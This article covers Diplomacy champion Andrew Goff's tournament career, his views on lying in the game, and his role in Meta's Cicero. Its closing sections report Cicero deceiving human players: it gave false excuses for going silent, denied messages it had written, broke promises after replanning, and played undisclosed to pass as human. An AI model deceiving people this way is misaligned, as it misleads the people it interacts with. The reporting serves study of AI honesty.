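# Andrew Goff, world Diplomacy champion and co-author of Meta's Cicero

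## The game of Diplomacy and Goff's tournament record

Andrew Goff is an Australian player of Diplomacy, a board game of war and negotiation set in early twentieth-century Europe. He won the World Diplomacy Championship in 2009, 2011 and 2018. Cyrille Sevin of France is the only other player to have won it three times. Goff later worked with researchers at Meta on Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy by negotiating in ordinary English, and co-authored the 2022 *Science* paper on it.

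### How the game works

Allan Calhamer's game Diplomacy has seven players, who control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey from 1901 onward. The board has 34 marked regions called supply centers, each of which supports one army or fleet. Players build units when they gain centers and disband them when they lose centers. A player who holds 18 centers, a bare majority, wins outright, which players call a solo.

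Diplomacy has no dice. Each turn, players first talk privately in twos and threes, making plans and promises. Then everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. All units are equally strong, so a lone attack on an occupied region fails. The attacker needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength and may belong to another player. Nobody gets far without help, but no rule obliges players to keep their promises. An attack on someone who expected cooperation is called a "stab".

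Many games have no outright winner. Defenders can arrange their units so that each supports the next and nobody can break the line. The survivors then vote on a draw or play until time runs out. In *My WDC 2018 Experience*, Lovelace describes a game in which three eastern players held such a line against three western ones. Lovelace submitted the same orders turn after turn while somebody vetoed every proposed draw.

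### Championships and Goff's results

Tournament organizers have never agreed on how much a draw should count. Most championships run several rounds, reshuffle the players between them and convert each result into points. Some scoring systems reward sharing a draw with few other players, while others reward the number of centers a player holds at the end. Many events then send the seven highest scorers to a final board, whose winner takes the title. Others give the title to the player with the most points. Goff has won the world championship under both formats.

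| Year | Event | Goff's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Bismark Cup (best results over a season in Australia and New Zealand) | First |
| 2009 | World championship, Columbus | First, ahead of Daniel Lester and Jim O'Kelley |
| 2009 | North American championship, Columbus | First |
| 2011 | World championship, Sydney | First, ahead of Grant Steel and Liam Cosgrave |
| 2016 | World championship, Chicago | Third, behind Chris Brand and Doug Moore |
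| 2018 | World championship, Washington | First, ahead of Doug Moore and Adam Sigal |
| 2018 | North American championship, Washington | First |
| 2019 | World championship, Marseille | Second, behind Gwen Maggi |

Goff's two North American titles add less to his record than they seem to. In both years the North American championship was held in the same city as the world championship, so he appears to have won both titles with the same weekend's play.

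Sevin won in 1997, 2001 and 2013, and also finished second twice and third once, giving him six top-three finishes to Goff's five. Nobody had passed the two of them by December 2026. The five world championships since Marseille have had five different winners: Lester in 2022, Jamal Blakkarly in 2023, Nicolas Sahuguet in 2024, Noam Brown (one of Goff's co-authors on Cicero) in 2025 and Mikalis Kamaritis in 2026. Sahuguet's win was his second title, putting him level with Maggi and Moore. In 2023, Diplomacy World reported, Blakkarly and the runner-up both finished the final board on 14 centers, and a tie-break decided the championship.

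Goff has not finished in the top three of a world championship since 2019, nor in the top three of the Virtual Diplomacy Championship, an annual tournament played online by live voice since 2020. He may have kept playing, as lower placings are harder to trace.

### Columbus, 2009

Goff earned his trip to the 2009 world championship by winning a second Australian championship. Sean Colman, a fellow player, had donated the trip as the prize. The event is unusually well documented because Goff, several opponents and the tournament director all wrote about it in the summer 2009 issue of Diplomacy World, a hobby magazine, though their accounts don't agree.

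His preparation began a week earlier at the Boston Massacre, a smaller tournament. Goff wrote that he was "playing nice" there and stabbed nobody, because he was building a reputation for Columbus. He finished second. Jim Burgess, whom Goff and two partners eliminated in one of those games, thought Goff had a nearly certain win when he settled for a draw with 14 centers. Burgess made him the favorite for the world title as a result.

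The championship ran to 23 games over four rounds at the Origins Game Fair, with no final board. Goff hated the scoring system. In his first game, he was playing England and holding a defensive line with Germany when Germany stabbed him. Goff attributed the stab to the scoring. A three-way draw with one center left scored far better than a four-way draw with six, so the German player had a reason to cut someone out. The line collapsed, and Lester, playing Italy, betrayed a trusting Austrian ally and won outright.

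Christian MacDonald, who talked to Goff after the last round, reported that this defeat changed how Goff played. Goff copied what was winning in that room, which MacDonald presumed meant allying with a less experienced player and letting that player grow until the right moment. In the second round, though, Goff played France, and England went to Jonathan Hill, whom he had deliberately spared in Boston. By Goff's account, Hill could hardly imagine being stabbed by him. Goff stabbed him and finished with 20 centers.

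People argued about the third round. Goff played Germany and had a solid alliance with an inexperienced French player. Mark Zoffel, as Italy, and David Maletsky, as Russia, opposed them. The next round was due to start at six, so the two tried to run down the clock by using all the time the rules allowed for writing orders. Goff conceded that this was legal but said he would not have done it himself. Around six, the players held a series of secret votes on conceding the game to Goff, and each one failed. Then the French player let others see his ballot, which showed that he was not the one blocking the concession. Goff admitted that he saw it and wrote that he wished he hadn't. France and Russia then moved their units out of their own centers, and Goff won the game with 21 centers.

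Goff and Zoffel both had an obvious interest in whether Goff would have won anyway. Goff thought he would have, given one more game year, while Zoffel thought the defense could hold for some time.

The timing mattered even more than the ballot, because Lester had won a second game and was well ahead. Goff had resigned himself to second place. According to Zoffel, 29 people had signed up for the last round, and Lester offered to sit out, which would have left exactly four tables of seven and let play begin without Goff. Zoffel wrote that the director, Dan Mathias, refused and gave no reason. Mathias's report is hard to reconcile with this, because he wrote that he looked for extra players to fill the tables unless somebody volunteered to step out. In either case, the round had not begun when Goff's game ended. Colman handed in Goff's entry card at once, Mathias closed the entries, and Maletsky,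 who had been at Goff's table, was too late to play.

Goff drew Austria for the last game, and Colman drew Russia at the same table. Zoffel, who watched most of the game, was certain that Colman had planned all along to give his countryman the win. In Goff's version, Colman stabbed him in mid-game and lost Budapest as a result, and Goff then placed an army where Colman could not risk attacking him again. Near the end Goff had 11 centers and took seven more in one sweep, from Bulgaria to Brest. He wrote that Colman was the only player who tried to stop him. Colman finished eighth and did not speak to him until they reached the airport. That silence would be strange if Colman had thrown the game on purpose, though the story comes from Goff.

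Goff won three of his four games outright, and there were only seven outright wins in the whole tournament. Lester had two wins and two three-way draws. Without the third-round game, Goff would have had two wins and no draws, so the title did depend on that game. Mathias, who had run tournaments for twenty years, called this one "the most volatile and contentious tournament I have ever run". Maletsky complained more broadly that the organizers had recruited complete beginners to fill tables, and that it was luck who sat beside one. That objection weakens any result from Columbus, including Lester's. Zoffel, the angriest of the writers, did not hold it against Goff and named him as clearly one of the two best players there.

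### Washington, 2018

By 2018 Goff's main rival was Doug Moore, an American who had won the title in 2007 and 2017. The two had met on the final board in Chicago in 2016. *WDC 2016* records that Goff played Russia and Moore played Germany. The finalists knew only that the game would end between two and four o'clock. Chris Brand, who had the sixth choice of country and took Italy, beat them both.

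Washington also used a final board. Chris Martin described the format beforehand in Diplomacy World (2018). About 100 people would play over three days, with four preliminary rounds, and each person could play in at most three. One clock would time every table and keep running while players read out their orders, so time spent on a muddled position would shorten the next turn's negotiations. The seven best scorers would meet on Sunday, and whoever held the most centers when the director called time would be champion.

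The scores that Valis2501, Claesar and dancing queen (2018) and other members of the webDiplomacy site collected in the thread *2018 World Diplomacy Championships* make it possible to work out much of what happened. An outright win earned 100 points. In other games the numbers fit a simple rule. Square each player's centers, add up the squares, and give each player the matching share of 100 points:

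score = 100 × (own centers)² ÷ (sum of every player's centers squared)

Goff finished his three preliminary games with 17, 7 and 11 centers. The first game left him one center short of an outright win and earned him 74.1 points under this rule. Moore got 74.9 from his first game with only 16 centers because five players shared the remaining 18, while Goff's three surviving opponents held 7, 6 and 4. Opponents' squared counts add up to less when their centers are spread among more players.

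Moore then took 67.5 points from his second game and won his third outright, which gave him 242.4 points going into Sunday. Jordan Connors, who had also won a game outright, was second with 166.6, and Sigal was third with 139.2. Goff was fourth with 135.8, trailing Moore by more than the value of an outright win.

None of it counted toward the title once the final began. Moore had first choice of country and took France. Russia, Germany and Turkey went next, and Goff, choosing fifth, took England from the three that were left. The final scores correspond to these positions:

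| Player | Country | Centers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Goff | England | 14 | 51.6 |
| Adam Sigal | Italy | 12 | 37.9 |
| Ruben Sanchez | Russia | 6 | 9.5 |
| Doug Moore | France | 2 | 1.1 |
| Connors, Brad Blitstein, Bill Hackenbracht | Germany, Turkey, Austria | 0 | 0 |

Goff won the championship by two centers, without winning a game outright all weekend. Moore still had far more points in the overall standings, 267.8 to Goff's 206.2 (every finalist's total is a tenth more than the sum of the rounds). Moore would have kept the title comfortably if Washington had awarded it on accumulated points, as Columbus did. Washington instead decided the championship on a final board, and the players knew this when they sat down.

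Goff talked about the weekend soon afterwards on an Australian podcast, and Amby lists the subjects they covered in *Interview with Andrew Goff*. They discussed Moore's play in the earlier rounds as the greatest challenge of the tournament, and England as the country Goff least liked to play. Goff also explained his opening in the final, in which he did not move his unit in Liverpool, and why he had wanted to be the first player in the west to be stabbed. They then discussed how a player at that level avoids becoming everybody's main target.

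## Goff's case for honest play

Goff set out his view of lying in "Taking Your Game to the Next Level", a strategy article that Diplomacy World published in 2009, before the championship in Columbus. "Diplomacy players lie too much," he wrote, adding that he was not taking an ethical stand. He argued that because the rules allow lying, many players lie from start to finish or assume that lies have no consequences. He compared this to baseball, where a pitcher may walk a batter on purpose but doesn't do it all the time just because he can.

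Goff's own limit was two lies a game, and only if he needed them. He thought most experienced, successful players would be unlikely to tell more. He called a lie "your most powerful weapon" and thought it should define the game, which is a reason to use it sparingly. As an exercise, he suggested playing about one game in five without any lies, tricks or omissions. He warned that this would be very hard, but said it would force players to find other ways to succeed, which they could use in the rest of their games.

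Much of his other advice is about being useful and easy to deal with. With newer players, he suggested skipping long strategy discussions and instead asking what their favorite opening is and helping them play it, which will usually win an ally. He also recommended talking to players on the far side of the board and keeping negotiations quick and direct, since this lets a player get more negotiating done than anyone else.

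In the same article, Goff wrote that he had drawn "ridiculous moves" from opponents by insisting that an even guess was really two to one. He told readers to misdirect where they could, and to learn what motivates other players because that is the best way to manipulate them. Giving false odds seems like lying, but presumably his limit of two lies was meant mainly for promises and plans. "Honest play" in Goff's sense therefore leaves room for a good deal of deception. He said he didn't agree with all ten of the article's concepts, but the doubts he explained were about ideas such as judging every move by its speed, not about lying.

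### Announcing an attack

In emails to Vice published in 2023, Goff described how he changes sides. When he is attacking someone, he usually tells them, because "there's no point lying about it most of the time". The target then has a reason to believe him later when he says he won't attack.

Goff argued that warning a target about an attack doesn't help the target prepare, because people don't trust what an attacker tells them about his moves. They assume he is lying, then suspect that he is telling the truth as a trick, then wonder about a double bluff, and end up no better informed. This works best between players who are already enemies. An ally who hears that an attack is coming can pull units back to defend, and the qualifier "most of the time" allows for that case. At Columbus, Goff's stab of Jonathan Hill worked because Hill could hardly imagine it.

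Goff later told an interviewer that this style came with maturity, as he realized that lying was usually counterproductive, especially for a quick gain. A double-cross might win a player another fleet, but once the others know about it, they stop offering reliable alliances and information. In the 2009 article, Goff recalled losing heavily to adults when he first played tournaments as a teenager, and badly wanting them to accept him as an equal. "The Australian hobby bred a monster," he wrote, and he hoped he had moved beyond it. The change can't have come very late, because he had settled on his two-lie limit before he won any of his world titles.

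Little of Goff's other teaching is recorded. Amby's listing of the 2018 podcast interview gives only the topics, which included game theory, other players' excellent stabs, and how people from different cultures react to someone who presents himself as strong. There is no record of Goff coaching other players.

### When a lie pays

Goff's 2009 article contains a rough version of the argument that lying loses games. He divided a player's assets into supply centers and "diplomatic advantage", which includes trust and alliances, and treated the game as a constant exchange of one for the other. A seventh center is worth almost nothing compared with the trust that will bring more centers later. An 18th center wins the game, so trust has no further use. Players facing elimination should likewise use up all their goodwill to survive.

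The scoring at Washington in 2018 happens to follow the same pattern. Taking a seventh center from Doug Moore in the final would have added about three points to Ruben Sanchez's score, while an eighteenth center in Goff's first game would have added about 26 to Goff's.

A small model makes the trade-off more exact. It is an illustration, not Goff's own calculation. Suppose a lie gains *g* centers at once, and the victim then withholds cooperation worth *c* centers on every later turn. After each turn, the game continues with probability *d*. The liar therefore loses *c* on the next turn with probability *d*, loses it again on the turn after that with probability *d*², and so on:

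expected loss = c × (d + d² + d³ + …) = cd ÷ (1 − d)

The lie is worth telling only if *g* is larger than this. Suppose a lie gains two centers but loses half a center per turn afterward. If *d* is 0.9, the game will last nine more turns on average, so the expected loss is 4.5 centers and honesty is much better. If *d* is 0.5, the game will last one more turn on average, so the expected loss is half a center and the lie is better. The two options are equal when *d* is 0.8, or four more turns on average.

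So the case for honesty is strongest early in the game and disappears at the end. On a turn that everyone knows is the last, *d* is zero and any profitable lie is worth telling. Players expect this, so they stop believing promises about the last turn. They then have less reason to keep promises on the turn before, and the same problem can spread to earlier turns. Organizers can limit this effect by hiding the exact finishing time, as they did in the 2016 Chicago final.

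Tournament regulars also carry their reputations from one game to the next, so a lie can hurt them in later games. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, supported Goff on this point, saying that nobody wants to work with an untrustworthy player and that even a player with perfect tactics can't win alone. But a reputation for honesty can also make a betrayal more effective, as Goff's genuine honesty in Boston did for his stab of Hill in Columbus.

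In an anonymous game, nobody knows who they are playing, so a lie can't hurt the liar in future games. That weakens the case for honesty, but the example above included only losses within a single game, and honesty was still the better choice when many turns remained.

The model leaves out several things that matter in a real game. It assumes the victim's cooperation is worth the same whatever the lie does, but a victim crippled by a stab has little cooperation left to offer and little capacity for revenge. The model may also understate what the liar gains. In his article, Goff repeats an idea from Luke Clutterbuck, a strong Australian player of the 1980s, that a center taken from an enemy counts twice because the enemy loses it too (Goff said that players had since discredited this as a complete guide to play). But the victim can also warn everyone else, which makes the lie more damaging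 to the liar, though the others have to decide whether to believe the warning.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested much of this logic with programs that could agree on joint plans, or contracts, and then break them. According to DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (2022), some of the programs punished anyone who broke a contract, changing their own goals to try to make the offender do worse. The researchers then trained another program over many games to exploit the punishers. It broke a contract only when the immediate gain was large and the other side had little power to retaliate, which happened occasionally and late in the game. It kept more than 99.7% of its contracts and did slightly better than the punishers.

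That result fits the model well and also fits Goff's advice to lie rarely instead of never. It is weaker evidence about people, because the punishers kept retaliating only as the researchers had built them to, whereas a human victim may forgive the liar or need the liar's help against someone else.

*It Takes Two to Lie* (2020) includes an example of successful lying between human players. Its dataset contains 17,289 messages from games between members of the Diplomacy community. Senders marked whether each message was truthful, and recipients marked whether they believed it. In one game, Italy took control through a few well-timed lies, including a false offer of a draw near the end, which is when the model would predict a lie. A single game can't show that lying is a good policy in general, but this one is evidence against the claim that lying always loses.

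### Kostick's objection

Conor Kostick, an Irish writer and Diplomacy player, objects that this approach misses the point of the game. Allan Calhamer, who designed Diplomacy, meant players to need a stab to reach 18 centers. Kostick argues that people who play online with few stabs are playing a different game, and that their success at it shows little about Diplomacy as Calhamer conceived it.

The number of centers on the board supports Kostick's view. There are 34, so two loyal allies who conquer them all and share them equally finish with 17 each, one short of a win. One must then take a center from the other or settle for a draw. A player could in theory win without betraying anyone, by growing faster than a trusting ally or persuading the ally to give up centers, but a competent ally will notice the danger and stop helping well before then. The rules have also stayed close to Calhamer's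 design. Keith Hazelton, who edited Calhamer's *Introduction to Diplomacy* (1975), wrote that the game was complete by 1954 and had changed little since.

Goff's own results give Kostick more support. He stabbed Hill on the way to an outright win in Columbus, but took the Washington title without an outright win. The Washington result shows that a modern championship can reward something other than the outright win Kostick cares about, though it doesn't prove that Goff avoided stabs there. If a tournament gives its title to whoever leads when time runs out, a reliable alliance can be worth more than a risky attempt to win outright.

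Goff replied that the lesson of game theory is "Don't lie", and that top players agree. The first claim is too strong. In game theory, honesty is the better strategy under certain conditions, chiefly that enough of the game remains and that the victim can punish the liar. Without those conditions, the same reasoning favors lying. *Diplomacy and Game Theory* (1997) assumes that every player is an egoist and that the game's culture "typically admires guile, deviousness and ruthlessness". Moral scruples do little to restrain anyone in that setting. But an egoist with ten turns left still has good reason to keep promises, so Goff doesn't need to assume that his opponents are nice.

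The second half of the reply is better supported. Edi Birsan, a veteran player, wrote in the essay *Diplomacy* (2008) that elite games contain very few lies and even fewer stabs than the game's reputation suggests. Much earlier, Dave White had argued in *How to Lie Diplomatically* that players should lie selectively, using the story of the boy who cried wolf to explain why. Vice suggested that skill might matter because casual players can't find the best moves or plan far ahead, so they get more out of trickery, while strong players can build long, complicated plans on a dependable alliance. In the model's terms, cooperation is worth more to strong players, so they lose more by lying.

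These players agree on something narrower than "Don't lie", though. "Top level players pick their moments to be ruthless," Nolen said in the interview in which she backed Goff. The Diplomacy Briefing's *The Champion's Corner*, which collects lessons from 17 tournament winners of 2020, supports this. Bill Hackenbracht, who had lost all his centers in Goff's 2018 final, credited a later tournament win to being a nice guy. Conrad Woodring advised being fun to play with, because any player might end up deciding who wins. But a winner called Powa advised players never to stab for a scratch and to plan for the aftermath. Another, PezDeMer, described forming a three-way alliance in the west and reducing it until only one member was left.

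Champions' claims about their own honesty are weak evidence of how often top players lie, because a player who says in print that he hardly ever lies is asking future opponents to trust him. Goff's article appeared in the hobby's magazine the same year he played for the world title against some of the magazine's contributors. He may well have meant every word, and his advice to lie sparingly makes sense either way. Labeled messages like those in *It Takes Two to Lie* are better evidence, because the senders marked their own lies for researchers.

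Goff and Kostick are also arguing about slightly different things. Goff's claim is about lies, while Kostick's is about stabs, which don't require lies. Birsan gave his essay the alternative title "But… it was true at the time I said it!", the excuse of a player who made a promise sincerely and then saw a better option. Goff can be right that strong players should say few false things even if, as Kostick argues, somebody has to turn on an ally to reach 18.

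Kostick's distinction between online play and the real game is harder to defend. According to Amby's listing, by 2018 Goff was talking about online players coming to face-to-face tournaments and face-to-face players changing their styles.

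## Goff's work on Cicero

No public source records how or when Goff joined Meta's Diplomacy team. He co-authored the paper the team submitted to *Science* in September 2022. The byline gives his affiliation as Meta AI, but he could have been either an employee or a contractor.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the *Science* paper on Cicero, credits Goff, Karthik Konath and Markus Zijlstra with Diplomacy expertise and data annotation. All three are strong players (Konath won the European championship in 2024). Its note on contributions also lists 19 people who developed the algorithms, code and experiments and 15 who wrote the text, and Goff is in neither group. The byline is alphabetical, so his place in it doesn't indicate how much he did.

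In a question session that the Cicero team held on Reddit in December 2022 under the name MetaAI_Official, Goff wrote that he wasn't an AI specialist and that the way the team attacked problems "just blew my mind". Meta AI also posted clips of "Andrew" discussing Cicero's play with the researchers, and OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Diplomacy* identified the player in one of them as Goff.

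### How Cicero plans and writes

Cicero has a planner that picks moves and a language model that writes messages. The link between them is the intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to.

The language model is small, with 2.7 billion parameters. The team trained it on text from the internet and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the site webDiplomacy. A model with only this training imitates what players tend to write, whether or not it fits the moves they are about to make. To connect messages to moves, the team needed an intent for every message in the training data, but players don't record their intents.

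The researchers therefore trained another model to work out from a conversation which orders the two players would give. They first removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judging by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow. They also supplemented each conversation with invented lines in which both players confirmed their orders. On 194 messages that the researchers had labeled by hand, the simplest version identified the right orders 77% of the time and the final version 97%.

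During a game, the planner starts from a prediction of what humans would do, given the board and the conversation. False messages can easily distort that prediction. In one position, the imitation model gave England about a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to go to Belgium instead, although England had agreed to nothing, the model gave Belgium an 85% chance.

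The planner corrects for this with an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that players want a good result but mostly behave as humans do, a compromise that Meta AI (2022) described as balancing consistency with the dialogue against rationality. For each move a player might make,

predicted probability ∝ (probability that a human would play it) × exp(expected score ÷ λ)

The smaller λ is, the further the prediction moves from human habit toward the best move. Suppose the imitation model gives Germany an 80% chance of holding still and a 20% chance of attacking, and the attack is worth 0.03 more, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1. If λ is 0.03, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of about 2.7, which raises its probability to 40%. If λ is 0.3, the probability rises only to about 22%, while at 0.001 the attack is practically certain. Cicero uses a spread of values from 0.001 to 0.3,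 with some adjustments for the position, because some opponents follow convention and their own messages more closely than others.

The expected scores depend on what everyone else does, so the planner repeats the calculation 256 times for each opponent, updating the predicted moves as it goes. It then picks the move that does best against all the predictions, with a slight preference for moves that fit what Cicero has already written. That move is Cicero's half of the intent. For the partner's half, the planner picks whichever of the partner's plausible moves helps Cicero most.

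The language model writes candidate messages based on the intent. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the partner's support, the message may be a request for that support. The planner recalculates the plan every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the latest plan when the turn ends.

Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it. One looks for nonsense, another for messages that contradict the intent, and a third for messages that would damage Cicero's position, such as one telling a victim where an attack is coming. Others block insults, repetition and topics Cicero has no information about, such as time zones.

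### What the expert players contributed

Diplomacy experts wrote sample opening messages, and the team inserted two of them into the conversation history before Cicero's first message of a game so that the language model would copy their style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, participants preferred the message generated with the samples 73% of the time.

Most of the documented work was expert annotation, in which strong players label messages so that researchers can train or test a system. In the test that bears most directly on Cicero's design, two experts rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations, before any filtering:

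| What the model used | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

"High quality" meant notably good compared with what an average human would write. The percentages in the last column represent 26, 37 and 47 messages out of 126. Luck would not easily explain the gap between the plain language model and Cicero, but the ten-message gap between the last two versions is weaker evidence. Intents were meant to make messages fit the plan, and they made a clearer difference there. The experts knew that models had written all the messages but not which model had written each one, so the comparison between versions is fair. However, they picked the situations for being interesting, so the percentages may not hold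 for an ordinary turn.

Annotators labeled messages from 11 games that Cicero played against people during development. The team used 1,448 of these messages to tune the nonsense filter and another 362 to evaluate it. The filter caught 83% of the nonsense in the evaluation set. At the setting the team chose, it rejected 63% of the tuning messages, although annotators had marked only 24% as nonsense, so it must have discarded more than half of the sensible ones. This was probably worthwhile, because Cicero could write another message within half a minute and one absurd message might lose it an ally.

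The evidence for the intent check is limited. The team had 1,013 annotated messages from five games by an early version of Cicero, but only 20 contradicted the intent. The check caught 13 of those (65%) and removed about 24% of the others. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. A Diplomacy expert read messages from five more games, in which Cicero played against itself, and found that most of what the check removed wasn't clearly inconsistent. Much of it was "generic waffle", and the expert thought the conversations were better without it.

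The third filter estimates how each message would affect Cicero's score. It drops the worst three of eight candidate messages, but only when their estimated values differ noticeably. In a test on 127 scenarios, experts compared a message the filter had kept with one it had dropped. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

How much of this labeling Goff did is unknown. Bakhtin and colleagues say that two expert players who co-wrote the paper rated the 126 situations, but don't name them. Goff, Konath and Zijlstra are the obvious candidates, though at least one of them was not a rater. For the other tests the paper mentions only experts or annotators, so none of these results can be credited to Goff personally.

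The case that intents and filters improved Cicero's conversation rests largely on the expert players' ratings, because the team's automatic tests couldn't replace them. In simulated games against six programs that imitated human players, Cicero averaged 32.0% of the score. It averaged 35.5% without intents and 35.8% without the nonsense filters. The imitation programs responded to how many messages they received and hardly at all to the content, so a version that sent more messages did better even if more of them were nonsense. The team also didn't try a language model without intents on human opponents. Emily Dinan, one of the lead researchers, explained on Reddit that it would probably frustrate people and that they would quickly recognize it as an AI.

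### The blitz league

The team had planned to test Cicero in games with 24 hours per turn. Dinan told the player AnArgumentativeFool on Reddit that such games can take months and that the team couldn't have played enough of them. The team chose blitz games with five-minute negotiation turns instead. Goff added that a slower format would have needed "anti-weirdness" measures, since a player who answers within five minutes at any hour would not seem right.

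Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online blitz league against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Games ended after the 1908 game year if nobody had won, and the league used the same squared-centers scoring as the 2018 championship in Washington. Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so the opponents' average follows from Cicero's. An equal share, one-seventh or 14.3%, is a more useful comparison.

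Cicero ranked tenth by average score among the 83 competitors, fourth among the 46 who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five, behind someone who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which had 21 entrants. The tournament ranked entrants by the average of their best three games, which favors people who play often, and only six entrants played five or more.

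Cicero's opponents in the league varied in skill. Goff credited Zijlstra with a large part in organizing the event, by getting people to play many games and keeping a good balance among them. In a Reddit thread by edwardzachary785, Specialist-Regret241 and MetaAI_Official, the team said that the league included newcomers as well as people who had done well in other tournaments. Specialist-Regret241, who claimed to be a generally poor player, had done better than Cicero in two games out of three. This player saw a wide range of skill in the league but nobody from the very top of the game, apart from some "pretty good" players who had helped with testing and design. Fourteen of the 82 opponents finished with an average score of zero. The league is good evidence that Cicero was better than most people who play online blitz games, but little evidence of how it would have done on a championship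 final board.

Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that the time pressure of short turns also made Cicero's mistakes less conspicuous. Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, recalled on a 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that the bot would occasionally deny having written something still visible in the chat. People assumed they were dealing with someone tired, drunk or trolling. One player mentioned suspecting a bot in a chat after a game, but nobody followed it up.

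Nobody had told the players that these games included a program, although webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research. The team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human and expected players to treat a known program differently. In the team's earlier experiments without conversation, several people had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. After the league games, the team told everyone that Cicero had played and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

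Goff took part in at least some discussions about how to treat these players. Diplomacy players like to talk a game over afterwards, which Cicero couldn't do. Goff wrote that the team could have had a human write those messages, but every solution "felt like we'd be faking it". He thought the team had been as honest with the community as it could be, and that concern for honesty underpinned the whole project. That description is generous, because the test needed participants not to know what they were playing against, though leaving Cicero silent after games avoided a second pretense.

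### Goff's own games against Cicero

Goff also played against Cicero and, by his account, lost several times. In one of those losses, Cicero guided a beginner who was also in the game. Goff's 2009 article had recommended a similar way of winning over newer players.

Goff estimated that he "probably" had a winning record against Cicero overall. Nobody has published a list of these games, so it is unclear how many there were, which versions of Cicero he faced or what he counted as a win. In a seven-player game, a winning record could mean finishing ahead of Cicero more often than behind it, or taking more than a seventh of the points. The *Science* paper includes extracts from test games between Cicero and some of its authors, but doesn't identify which ones.

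Still, if a three-time world champion wasn't sure he had come out ahead, Cicero must have been a serious opponent. Goff was only giving his impression, though, and he had reason to think well of a program he had worked on.

### What Cicero's makers took back to the board

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behavior, includes Zijlstra's later account of what he had learned from the team's programs. The lessons he applied in his own play came from Diplodocus, a program Meta built for the version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk.

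Diplodocus often gave up areas that human players would defend no matter what. In one game it played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could build no new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. When he is under attack, Zijlstra now similarly pushes for regions that are easier to hold, mainly Scandinavia and Iberia, and worries less about his home centers. This helped him keep pace with the program for a long time in one tournament.

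Zijlstra has not copied everything Diplodocus does. As Germany, it built mostly fleets and relied on France not to attack its weak western border, and most French players left it alone. Zijlstra suspected that experienced players could raise their average results by doing the same, but he hated the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

When Cicero planned something that another player wouldn't like, it often stopped writing to that player. Zijlstra explained that every candidate message was honest about the plan, so the filter for strategic value rejected them all. On the next turn, Cicero often apologized for not seeing the player's message in time and said it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumed the language model had learned this from human players, who often write such things after a silence. Players tended to accept the excuse and keep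 cooperating, unless Cicero used it on the same person repeatedly.

The excuse was false, so the questions about Cicero's honesty go beyond the design of its intents. Zijlstra's explanation of the silences may also be incomplete. The value filter described in the *Science* paper removes only three of eight candidate messages, so it would not have silenced Cicero by itself. Other filters may have rejected the rest, or the silences may have come from the separate model that determines whether Cicero writes to a player at all.

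Brown told Latent Space that he had needed to understand Diplomacy well enough to debug the program, because a strange move might be a bug or a brilliant idea. He entered tournaments, watched tutorials and commentary, and learned from some of the program's unusual moves. He kept playing after Meta released Cicero, came third in the 2024 Virtual Diplomacy Championship and won the world championship in San Francisco in 2025.

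Brown said that he did not use Cicero during the championship, but that taking inspiration from its play had helped him. He also credited several years of study and practice, and the two effects are hard to separate.

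## Goff's claims that Cicero was honest, and the evidence

Goff's best-known statement about Cicero's honesty dates from the team's question session on Reddit on 8 December 2022. A colleague had written that Cicero might change its mind about a move it had discussed, but didn't lie on purpose to mislead opponents. Goff agreed, writing from the team's shared account, MetaAI_Official, that Cicero "only ever 'lied' by accident". He had watched the system play, and said you could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

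In early 2023, Goff told Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, even if it openly told players it was attacking them. He told Wired that year that Cicero does stab, "just rarely". These claims are compatible, because a player can stab someone without having said anything false.

Others at Meta made similar claims. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, described it as "designed to never intentionally backstab", and a promotional video presented it as "fundamentally honest". In *Science*, Bakhtin and colleagues more cautiously called it "largely honest".

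### False promises, dropped promises and invented facts

Cicero could mislead people in several ways, and Goff's explanation doesn't fit them all equally well. A false promise contradicts Cicero's plan when Cicero sends it. A dropped promise matches the plan at first, but Cicero then replans and does something else. An invented fact is about something outside the game, such as the sender's personal life, which Cicero's plan doesn't cover.

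Goff was describing dropped promises. Cicero recalculates its plan after every message, so it can break a sincere promise within minutes. Suppose Cicero is playing France, and its planner calculates an expected 0.200 of the game's points from helping England hold the North Sea and 0.195 from helping Germany take it. Cicero truthfully promises to support England. Germany then writes that it is attacking the North Sea this turn and wants help. The planner now rates the attack as likely to succeed and raises the expected share from joining it to 0.210.

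Cicero does have a slight preference for keeping its word. When it compares plans, it adds this to the expected score of each one:

0.003 × ln(probability that a human would play it, given the conversation)

If a human would be nine times as likely to support England as to attack, the promise is worth 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007. The attack is worth 0.010 more than the support, so Cicero attacks. Even if a human would be 99 times as likely to keep the promise as to break it, the promise would be worth only about 0.014, or 1.4 of the 100 points in a game.

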